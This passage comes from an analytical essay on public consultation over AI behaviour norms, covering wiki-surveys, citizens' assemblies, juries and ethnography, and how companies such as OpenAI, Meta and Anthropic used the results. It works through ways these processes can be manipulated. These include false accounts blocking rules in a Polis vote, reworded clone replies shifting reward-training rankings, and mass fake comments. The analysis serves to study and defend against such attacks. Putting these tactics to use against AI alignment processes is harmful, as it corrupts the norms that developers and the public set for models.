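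According to internal documents, the industry ran the campaign to give the commission's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The campaign could therefore succeed without changing his mind.

In a more recent case, an air-quality agency in Southern California received 20,000 emails before its board voted 7–5 against phasing out gas appliances. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency contacted about 175 of the senders and three of the five who replied said they hadn't sent the emails. Five replies are too few to show how many of the emails were fake, and the agency didn't establish that AI wrote them. The head of the firm behind the campaign, quoted by Government Technology, attributed the volume to "aggressive omni-channel outreach" to over half a million people.

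A California bill, as introduced in February 2026, would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments. This would be hard to enforce fairly because genuine residents also use AI to help draft theirs, as *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, points out.

AI companies' open consultations have the same weakness. A company can limit the damage by looking for good arguments in the comments and ignoring how many people sent each one, since a good argument is useful even if a bot sent it and is no stronger if it arrives 8.5 million times.

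### One changed vote

The number of votes matters in a wiki-survey because votes decide which statements succeed. In the exercise behind Anthropic's public constitution, each statement received about 139 votes on average. If the smaller of the two opinion groups cast a fifth of them, that would be about 28 votes per statement.

A statement needed a group-aware consensus score of about 0.723 to become a rule. Suppose 25 of the smaller group's 28 voters and 95 of the larger group's 111 agree with "The AI should ask patients how much they want to know". Polis adds one to each group's agree votes and two to its total, making the shares 26/30 and 96/113. The score is their product, 0.736, so the statement passes. If one person in the smaller group switches from "agree" to "disagree", that group's share falls by 3.3 points and the score drops to 0.708, so the statement fails. The same switch in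 the larger group would lower the score only to 0.729, which is still enough to pass.

False accounts could block even very popular rules. Suppose 27 of the 28 participants in the smaller group and 105 of the 111 in the larger group agree with a statement. Seven false accounts in the smaller group could block it by disagreeing. They would first have to vote like that group on other statements so that Polis placed them in it.

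Getting an unpopular rule accepted is harder. If only 11 of the 28 agreed and the larger group's votes stayed the same, an attacker would need 49 false accounts. Anyone who can imitate a small group can also use that group's veto to block rules.

Huang and colleagues recruited participants through a survey company, so an attacker would have had to get past that company's checks. They also made people vote on 30 statements before adding their own. This cut down on duplicates and nonsense, but it would deter bots less than bored participants.

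### Strategic voting and clones

People with one account each can manipulate a vote by misreporting what they want. In the earlier example of three replies to the man, 55 raters ranked them A, C, B and the other 45 C, B, A. Reply C, which asks how much he wants to know, won a larger average share of its comparisons than A, the frank reply. But A would have won if 36 of the 55 had pretended to like C least.

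In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If at least three options can win, any voting rule that involves no chance and doesn't simply follow one person's ballot will, in some situation, reward a voter for misreporting their preferences. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens or whether voters would notice the opportunity. Majority voting between two options doesn't have this problem, because voting for the one you like less can never help you.

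Participants could have voted strategically even though they agreed or disagreed with one statement at a time, because only the highest-scoring statements went into the public constitution. A participant who cared mainly about one statement could have helped it by disagreeing with popular rivals that she actually liked. Participants presumably didn't know where the cut-off would fall, which made this difficult. But keeping the rules secret is an awkward defence for a process that is supposed to give people reasons to accept its result.

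Another tactic is to submit the same statement many times in different words. Twenty versions of "The AI should explain any scan in full" could fill twenty places on a list and make this one disagreement dominate Polis's map, changing who is in which group. That might help families who hear a diagnosis before the patient does, because Polis would be more likely to identify them as a group, but the number of versions someone writes is a poor reason to give a minority a veto.

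In the 2023 exercise, three people independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by discussion, so that no idea gained weight through repetition. Anthropic limited repetition less strictly in its own constitution at the time, which used the word "harmless" six times.

Copies can also change which reply comes out ahead in reward training. Suppose 70 raters rank three replies A, C, B from best to worst, and 30 rank them C, B, A. A wins 70% of its comparisons on average and C wins 65%. If someone adds a reworded copy of B, which C always beats, C's average rises to 77% and overtakes A's 70%, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

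A method is clone-robust if adding near-copies hardly affects the scores. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Ariel Procaccia and colleagues showed that standard reward training lacks this property and proposed giving less weight to replies that closely resemble others. Hafid and colleagues relate this idea to their own rule for avoiding near-duplicates on a list of opinions. However, they identify duplicate opinions by who approved of them, so false accounts could disguise a copy by voting differently on it.

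### Getting into an assembly

Nobody can flood a citizens' assembly, because the organiser decides who is invited. Ancient Athens took this further and assigned jurors to courts by lot on the morning of the trial, which left little time to bribe them.

Random selection works only if recruiters follow the procedure. In 2018 the polling company that recruited for Ireland's Citizens' Assembly found that one of its staff had signed up seven replacement members without selecting them at random. There was no sign that this was meant to influence the result, but it shows that an attacker might need to corrupt only one recruiter.

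Committed groups can also gain influence when most other people decline to take part. The Swiss assembly sent 7,000 letters, which produced 177 volunteers for 40 seats. Suppose a campaign had 1,000 supporters in a population of two million, all of whom would accept an invitation. Three or four would receive a letter by chance. They would make up about 2% of the volunteers, compared with 0.05% of the population, and could expect a little under one seat. This would require almost nothing of the campaign, but it couldn't choose which supporter got in.

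One persuasive participant could sway a group, since groups in the American university deliberation moved towards the side that speakers took. Nobody in that study was trying to manipulate anyone, so it shows only that the opportunity exists. Small groups and a speaking queue limit how many people one participant can reach.

Lobbyists could approach assembly members between sessions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, published good practice principles in 2020 that recommend protecting assembly members' privacy, partly to prevent interest groups from bribing or lobbying them. Holding an assembly over a weekend rather than several months leaves less time for lobbying, but also less time for members to learn.

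Members can also influence the result by leaving. If an assembly splits 22 to 18 in favour of the frank chatbot and five of the 22 stop coming, the minority becomes the majority. Most people who drop out are probably ill or busy, but their absence can bias the result just as much. The hospital could pay for members' time and childcare, and compare the first questionnaires of members who left with those of members who stayed.

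There are few recorded cases of anyone deliberately capturing an assembly. That may be because choosing members by lottery prevents it, or because most assemblies only give advice and so aren't worth capturing. If AI companies promised to adopt whatever an assembly decided, lobbyists would have more reason to try.

### What informants want an ethnographer to believe

People who control an ethnographer's access can manipulate her without money or software. A hospital manager could send her to the ward with the best reputation, and a senior nurse could suggest that she talk to the families who get on well with staff. These gatekeepers may think they are being helpful.

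Informants have more reason to mislead an ethnographer if they expect her account to become a rule. In colonial Malawi and Zambia, the accounts of custom that chiefs and older men gave officials became rules. Those officials could have reduced the problem by also asking women and young men, but a project that recorded customary law in Kenya in the 1960s still relied on panels made up mostly of older men. On the ward, an eldest son who learns that the ethnographer is advising on the chatbot may say that eldest sons have always made the decisions in families like his.

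The most famous dispute about misleading informants concerns the anthropologist Margaret Mead, who spent about nine months in American Samoa in 1925 and 1926. In *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928), she described adolescence there as relatively easy and young people as fairly free to have casual sex. Derek Freeman, who had done his own fieldwork in Samoa, argued in *Margaret Mead and Samoa* (1983) that she was badly wrong and that Samoans valued virginity highly. He later claimed that two young women had fooled her by joking that they spent their nights with boys. One of them, by then in her eighties, had confirmed this in an interview.

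Others have since defended Mead against this charge. Martin Orans examined her field notes and concluded that she had other sources, though he thought many of her claims were too vague to test. Paul Shankman found that the elderly woman had given inconsistent answers, and that Mead hadn't relied on her for the claims in question. The woman had also once held a ceremonial title for which virginity mattered, so she had a reason to deny that the jokes were true.

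Freeman's informants also had interests. He held a chiefly title and learned much of what he knew from senior men, who were likely to describe how young people ought to behave. Mead spent much of her time with adolescent girls, who may have exaggerated. The hospital's ethnographer would run the same risk if she heard only from consultants or only from junior nurses.

The supposed hoax on Mead would have done more damage if she had spoken to only two people. An ethnographer can guard against being misled by talking to people whose interests conflict and by checking what they say against what they do. A long stay also helps, because a doctor can pretend to be considerate for an afternoon but would find it hard to keep that up for a year. These methods don't protect readers from the ethnographer's own bias.

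### Cheap crowds and small rooms

Large, open processes are easy to flood with fake participants, while small, closed ones depend on a few people whom an attacker might influence or replace. Stricter entry checks make flooding harder but keep out some of the people a developer most needs to hear from, such as undocumented immigrants who won't show identity documents. A hospital that let only verified patients vote on how its chatbot should behave would stop most bots, but it would also exclude relatives, such as a patient's daughter.

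The hospital could avoid part of this trade-off by letting anyone suggest rules but allowing only randomly invited people to vote on them. Flooding the hospital with suggestions would then mostly waste the time of the people reading them. Sending the invitations by post would make fake voters harder to create, and would cost much less than running an assembly.

The hospital could also ask a few of the same questions in both an open survey and a survey of people invited by post. If 90% of respondents to the open survey wanted the chatbot to explain every scan, but only 55% of those invited by post did, the hospital should find out why before writing a rule. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to find the open survey, or somebody may have paid for responses to it. The gap wouldn't show which had happened, but to avoid creating one, an attacker would have to manipulate both surveys by similar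 amounts.

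## What organisers control and whether the result binds them

The hospital chooses the consultation's question, who answers it and what happens to their answers. It could therefore rig the consultation without the false accounts or friendly nurse that an outsider would need. Every organiser has to make these choices, and most probably make them in good faith, but even then the choices can determine which norm the chatbot ends up with.

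### Nine choices between a question and a model

Suppose most of the public would support this norm if they thought about it: "The chatbot should ask everyone who pastes in a report how much they want to know." Before the norm reaches a model, the organiser has to choose a topic, a sample, the prompts or seed statements, a briefing, the experts, a moderation method, a threshold, the final wording and whether to approve the result.

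The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people exercise power by keeping issues off the agenda as well as by winning arguments. Meta looks for forum topics that are significant, difficult and broad, meaning they affect a whole category of governance rather than one product. That is sensible, but it makes Meta unlikely to hold a forum on whether it should sell a particular pair of glasses. One of its guiding questions in 2024 was "How should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences to users?" Someone who thinks an agent should wait until it is spoken to would first have to reject the question. If the hospital asks how its chatbot should explain serious results, it likewise assumes that the chatbot should explain them.

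Organisers also choose the sample. Anthropic's 2023 exercise included only people who had recently talked and read about AI, and OpenAI's survey included only people who could read English.

For each prompt, OpenAI generated three responses meant to cover different realistic opinions and added a fourth from its model GPT-4o. A participant who wanted a different reply, such as "ask him first", could only suggest it in her written reasons and hope a researcher noticed.

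The briefing and the experts can miss the same arguments. Before Meta's 2025 forum on AI glasses, 56.5% of the American participants questioned a chatbot that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab had loaded only with the briefing materials. It wouldn't answer questions that went beyond them. This presumably reduced invented facts, but the chatbot couldn't help anyone find an argument that the briefing had missed. The committee that vetted the briefing also supplied many of the experts, so such an argument may not have come up on the panels either.

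In a wiki-survey, a moderator might delete the norm as a duplicate of "The AI should ask clarifying questions". If the moderator kept it, it would still need enough votes to pass a threshold. Anthropic's researchers chose their threshold so that the number of ideas they kept would match the number in the company's own constitution. If that document had been half as long, they would have set a higher threshold and kept fewer of the public's statements.

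Someone then rewrites the successful statements as instructions. "Ask everyone how much they want to know" could become "Be considerate towards patients". Supporters of the original statement would still recognise it, but it wouldn't require the chatbot to ask anything. OpenAI says it didn't check its final proposals with participants, so they had no chance to object. Finally, the company's staff approve or reject the text.

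If the norm had an independent 90% chance of being kept at each of the nine choices, it would reach the model only 39% of the time (0.9⁹), even if the organiser had nothing against it.

### What a jury can say

The format of a consultation also limits what people can say. Ned Crosby, an American political scientist, devised the citizens' jury in the early 1970s. Typically, one or two dozen people spend several days hearing witnesses on a set question and then deliver recommendations.

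In two British juries, the organisers' question limited what jurors could vote for. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, asked 36 jurors to choose between AI systems for four purposes, two of them medical. The more accurate a system was, the less it could explain its decisions. Jurors preferred accuracy in the medical cases, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in the others. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that this trade-off is often unnecessary, because a model that people can understand may be just as accurate. A juror who agreed with her could say so in discussion, but could not vote for a system that combined the highest accuracy with the fullest explanations.

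The courtroom model also separates jurors from witnesses. A woman whose family hid her mother's cancer may know more about such secrets than anyone else in the room. But as a juror she is there to weigh other people's evidence, and if she tells her own story, the others may think she is biased. Sanders wanted deliberation to make room for this kind of testimony. Jurors also have to produce recommendations for whoever commissioned them. "The hospital shouldn't have a chatbot" may fall outside the question, and "we still can't decide" looks like a failure even when it is accurate.

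Organisers can give up some control. In 2005, a jury in Halifax, England, first discussed a local issue its members had chosen, then the assigned topic, nanotechnology. The jury's backers included Greenpeace and a nanotechnology centre at Cambridge, so neither critics nor enthusiasts had sole control of the evidence. The hospital could similarly ask a patients' group that distrusts the chatbot to choose half the witnesses.

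### Why participants came to like AI more

Meta's forums have a single commercial sponsor, and participants have consistently left them with a better opinion of AI. The Stanford lab combined three questions about whether AI has positive effects on people's everyday lives, their work and their personal lives:

| Forum | Country | Positive before | Positive after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, chatbots | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
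| | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 2024, AI agents | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2025, AI glasses | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% |

Opinion rose all ten times, by an average of 7.6 percentage points. If it had been equally likely to rise or fall each time, ten rises in a row would happen about once in a thousand times, so luck is a poor explanation.

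Americans still became less positive between the 2023 and 2025 forums. The figure before deliberation fell by 11.6 percentage points. The figure after deliberation fell from 54.4% to 47.2%, a drop of 7.2 points, although the Stanford report gives it as 9.7. The 2025 American participants finished their forum slightly less positive than the 2023 participants had been at the start of theirs.

The rises may have happened because people learned something. In the 2025 forum, 57.9% of participants spent no time using AI for work or school, and many may not have known what it could do for them. Participants also became more opposed to glasses that are always recording and to having no rules about their use in public, which someone trying to sell AI glasses would be unlikely to want. Similar shifts have happened without Meta's involvement. Participants in Arnesen and colleagues' academic experiment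 became more supportive of government uses of AI, and members of the Swiss assembly reported a more favourable view of AI, although a university's AI centre ran that assembly.

The other explanation is persuasion. Meta sells the products under discussion and helps to develop the briefing materials. Some people ought to be disappointed by what they learn, especially where hopes are high, but in Nigeria the positive share rose from 77% to 89%. American participants in the glasses forum got better at defining AI terms but learned almost nothing about what data language models use, one of the facts most likely to worry them. 20% of them also agreed that the discussion platform "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions".

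That 20% is hard to interpret. The platform was designed to encourage quiet people to speak and groups to consider both sides, and some participants may have counted this as influence. Others will agree with almost any statement in a questionnaire. The Stanford report doesn't give the direction in which the 20% felt pushed, or whether their opinions changed more than other participants' did.

The Stanford lab could start by publishing the control groups' answers to the same questions, to show whether the events caused the rises. To find out why, it could randomly give each small group one of two accurate briefings, one prepared with Meta and the other by its critics. Learning would be the better explanation if opinion rose after both. If it rose after Meta's briefing and fell after the critics', the result would depend mostly on who wrote the briefing. The lab could also ask participants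 again six months later, since 87% of the Americans found the event valuable and some of their goodwill towards AI may have come from enjoying the weekend.

### What OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic did with the answers

OpenAI sorted the proposals from its survey into changes of principle and clarifications, where participants wanted something that OpenAI already intended but had worded loosely in the Model Spec. It warned that proposals affecting higher-authority rules were less likely to succeed. In its internal review, it weighed the proposals against safety policy and product changes already under way, and considered whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended.

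The outcomes for political and sexual content, two of the areas where participants had disagreed with the Spec most, were:

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | The Spec in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that persuasive political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted as a clarification | Contains the new wording |
| Allow political content tailored to particular people | Refused, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale | Still forbids it, at the highest level of authority |
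| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI had done more research and built safeguards | Still forbids it in most contexts |

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), ChatGPT may therefore write a speech in favour of a candidate, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also say the survey led to improvements in other passages, but don't specify them. The notes on later updates, up to August 2026, announce no change to any of the three rules.

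Even if the rule on erotica did change, it would be hard to attribute the change to the survey, because participants had asked for something OpenAI already wanted to do. The company had been considering a "grown-up mode" since users and developers asked for one in 2024. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would soon be able to generate erotica, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*.

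A model may also fail to follow a written rule. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation, the subject on which OpenAI had overruled its participants. OpenAI has since removed that model from ChatGPT, and reported in March 2026 that its newer models follow the Spec more closely.

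Meta's record is harder to check. In its overview of the forums, updated in March 2026, Meta names only one product change, "mute assist", a tool that detects speech automatically in the public virtual worlds of its Horizon platform. The tool came from a forum about bullying in the metaverse. Meta says that its forums often deal with long-term questions, so the results may influence several decisions over a long period. That may be true, but outsiders would need a document to check for that influence. In *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of AI, found no detailed specification for the behaviour of Meta's Llama models or Google DeepMind's Gemini. Readers therefore couldn't check whether the rules from the STELA sessions had reached Gemini either.

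Anthropic trained only a research model on the full public constitution. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), it then used one clause, a principle about respecting disability rights, to train a model that it released. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the old list of principles with a new constitution. In its announcement, the company credited comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude but didn't mention a public vote. The clearest contribution that the thousand Americans made to Claude is therefore the disability rights principle, and Anthropic no longer uses the document that contained it.

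### Participation-washing

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) called consultations "participation-washing" when they make a company look democratic but leave all of its power in place. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban policy, had already made this complaint in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). She classed consultation as a form of tokenism when the people consulted have no assurance that anyone will act on their views.

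OpenAI's announcement begins, "No single person or institution should define how an ideal AI should behave", but its own staff settled every disagreement between the participants and the Spec. OpenAI did publish the dataset and the proposals it hadn't adopted, which a company interested only in good publicity could have withheld.

Outsiders can't see a company's motives, so it is more useful to ask whether the public ever changed what the company did. OpenAI's record is weak by that standard. Participants helped it explain a principle it already held, and it rejected or postponed their requests for more freedom. This doesn't show that the decisions were wrong.

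Developers can give three main reasons for keeping the final decision. The first is safety, which is a strong reason in the case of tailored political messages because the risk falls on the voters who would receive them, nearly all of whom had no part in the survey. OpenAI also points out, as it did about erotica, that participants hadn't considered such wider effects.

Developers also have to obey the law. An assembly can't authorise a hospital to show a patient's records to relatives without the patient's consent if the law requires it.

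The third reason is expertise. It supports letting clinicians choose how to reach a goal the public has set, as Konya and colleagues did in their work on mental health. It gives clinicians less authority over whether the man should hear about his cancer before his family does, because that is only partly a medical question.

All three are good reasons to limit what the public can decide, but they don't justify letting the company alone judge when a limit applies. Another lawyer can check a legal objection fairly easily, but a safety objection is harder to check because "risk" could mean harm to users or embarrassment for the company. A developer could answer much of the criticism by listing its limits before it consults the public, then giving a reviewer it doesn't employ a written reason for each refusal.

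### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues, who include two researchers at Meta, offer a way to describe how much power a company has given up. They borrowed the idea from the levels of automation in self-driving cars, in which control passes from the driver to the machine. Here it passes from an organisation to a democratic process:

| Level | What the public process does | What it would mean at the hospital |
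|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Managers write the chatbot's rules |
| 1 | Informs the decision | An assembly makes recommendations, and managers use them as they like |
| 2 | Writes rules that take effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes them in a way it fixed beforehand | Managers can reject a rule only on grounds they listed in advance |
| 3 | Makes binding decisions, as long as they are feasible and within its remit | Managers must adopt the assembly's rules |
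| 4 | Starts automatically in specified circumstances, and binds | Every new version of the chatbot triggers an assembly |
| 5 | Also controls when and how such processes happen | Patients and the public decide what goes to an assembly |

They place Meta's forums and Anthropic's 2023 exercise at level 1, though they call Anthropic's case arguable. Anthropic could have reached level 2 by fixing in advance how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the public's statements. A binding promise to adopt them would have raised it to level 3. OpenAI's survey also belongs at level 1, because its staff were free to interpret the results.

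Meta has given up more power to its Oversight Board, a panel that reviews decisions about posts on its platforms. The board's rulings on individual posts are binding, which Ovadya and colleagues put at level 4, while its advice on general policy isn't binding and counts as level 1. But Meta didn't design the board to represent the public, so a body can have a great deal of power over a company without being very democratic.

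For this reason, the framework has a separate set of questions about quality, such as whether participants are representative and well informed, and whether the process can withstand manipulation. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving to a higher level too soon could bind an organisation to a bad decision. In the 2023 vote, for example, a promise to obey the result would have given someone a reason to create the few false accounts needed to block a popular rule.

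The levels can also mislead because an organisation that controls the agenda can choose to hand over only minor decisions. The hospital could reach level 3 by letting an assembly make a binding decision about the chatbot's greeting. An advisory assembly on whether to tell patients they are dying would rank lower, but might matter far more. An AI developer that promised to adopt a rule would also have to make its model follow it, and the audit of GPT-4.1 suggests that the developer would keep such a promise more reliably in the document than in the model's behaviour.

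Not every decision needs a high level. A common objection is that people should choose for themselves how they use AI, and Ovadya and colleagues agree that this would be ideal for most decisions. They think the moral case for sharing power is stronger when a decision affects third parties, when people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to make it worthwhile. The hospital's rule meets all three conditions. It affects the daughter as well as her father, he may learn of the default too late to change it, and he can't unlearn what the chatbot has told him. Level 2 would suit this rule because the hospital could keep a veto for legal and medical reasons but would have to name those reasons before the assembly met.

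### Who decides what the field notes mean

An ethnographer controls even more of her process than a pollster does. She chooses which hospital ward to study, which families to follow, which incidents to record and how to interpret them. In *On Ethnographic Authority* (1983), the historian James Clifford pointed out that the writer keeps control of an account even when it quotes many people, because she selects and arranges the quotations. She may also treat a patient's silence as evidence for a norm he has never heard of, whereas a survey respondent at least knows which question she answered.

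Ordinary fieldwork reaches level 1 at most on the Democracy Levels, and arguably not even that, since the scale is meant for processes in which participants have some kind of equality. The families can object when they are shown a draft, but the ethnographer decides whether their objections are right. If she also writes the chatbot's rule, others can't easily tell which parts came from the ward and which from her. The hospital's managers can still ignore all of it, much as the designers of the migraine software left out most of what its fieldworkers had learned.

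Some communities have taken part of this control back. In Canada, First Nations organisations developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in the late 1990s. Under these principles, a First Nation controls how researchers collect and use information about its people. The hospital could adapt the idea by letting a panel of patients, relatives and junior staff approve any rule drawn from the fieldwork.

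This would create a problem that a survey doesn't have. An ethnographer sometimes learns things that powerful people would rather keep quiet, and a panel run by consultants and eldest sons might veto those findings. The panel should therefore be able to veto the chatbot's rule but not the ethnographer's account, except for details that would expose someone. If she reports that daughters on the ward want a say and the panel rejects a rule that would give them one, readers could see both the finding and the refusal.
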